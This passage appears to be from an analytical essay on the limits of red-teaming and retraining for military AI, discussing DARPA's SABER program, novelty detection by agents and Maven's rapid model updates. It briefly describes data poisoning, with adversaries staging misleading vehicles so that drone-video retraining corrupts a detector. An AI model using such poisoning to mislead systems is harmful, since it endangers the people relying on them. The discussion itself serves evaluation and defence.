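They treat the half point as a sign that the agent detected the novelty, but an agent that always turned back would earn it without detecting anything. Such an agent might suit the enemy, since a trick that makes every jet turn back protects the store as well as a missile does. Handing over to a person makes most sense when that person has time and additional information, as Raven Sentry's analysts did. It does little good on a drone whose link to the operator has been jammed.

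Red-teaming can find a weakness before anyone dies from it. The two known SABER contracts add up to $7.9 million for work on two vehicles, without the cost of the vehicles, test ranges and government staff. The money does not buy a repair either, because DARPA excluded defensive work, although the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers. Nor can the search be complete. If an enemy has 20 workable tactics, and each experiment independently has a 20% chance of finding any one of them, four experiments leave

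20 · 0.8⁴ ≈ 8

undiscovered. Experiments by the same people are not independent, so the real number would probably be higher. DARPA eventually wants a software agent to recommend which attacks to try. This could make red-teaming cheaper, but an agent that selects from a collection of known techniques may have the same gaps as the people who assembled it.

Fast retraining avoids the need to imagine the tactic, but usually someone has to suffer it first. Singh and colleagues got encouraging results by training agents on 4,000 pairs of original and changed tasks. The agents did better on changes they had not met before, without getting worse at the original tasks. However, the same automated method produced both the training and test changes, so this is weaker evidence of how agents would handle tactics an enemy invents.

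Retraining also gives the enemy a new way to attack the system. Bastian's slides mention manipulating the environment to corrupt the training data, and DARPA says the exercises will test this kind of attack. A crew that knows its opponent retrains on every new drone video could show the drones vehicles meant to mislead the AI. Having people check the new examples would reduce the danger but slow retraining.

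Red-teaming also conflicts with the need to update models quickly. Companies retrained some of Maven's models overnight in 2022, while one SABER experiment takes at least a week. A force that updates its detector every few days must shorten the tests or test only a sample of the versions, and it will sometimes fight with a model that no red team has attacked.
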